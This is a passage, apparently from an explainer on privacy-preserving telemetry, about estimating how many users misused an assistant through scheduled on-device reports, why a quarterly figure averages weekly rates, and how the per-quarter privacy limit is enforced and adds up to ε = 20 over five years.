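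The quarterly figure is an average of weekly rates, not the share of users who misused the assistant at any time in the quarter. To measure that share, devices would have to store their labels and report only at the end of the quarter, so there would be no weekly estimates.

The developer also has to keep to the schedule. If fraud seemed to jump in week five, the developer might want to ask all the other groups immediately, but anyone who then had to report again in their scheduled week would exceed the promised limit. The software on the device should enforce that limit and let a user make up a missed report only if they still have an unused one for the quarter. Even then, the limit applies only to its stated period, so a user's total could reach ε = 20 after five years of quarterly reports.
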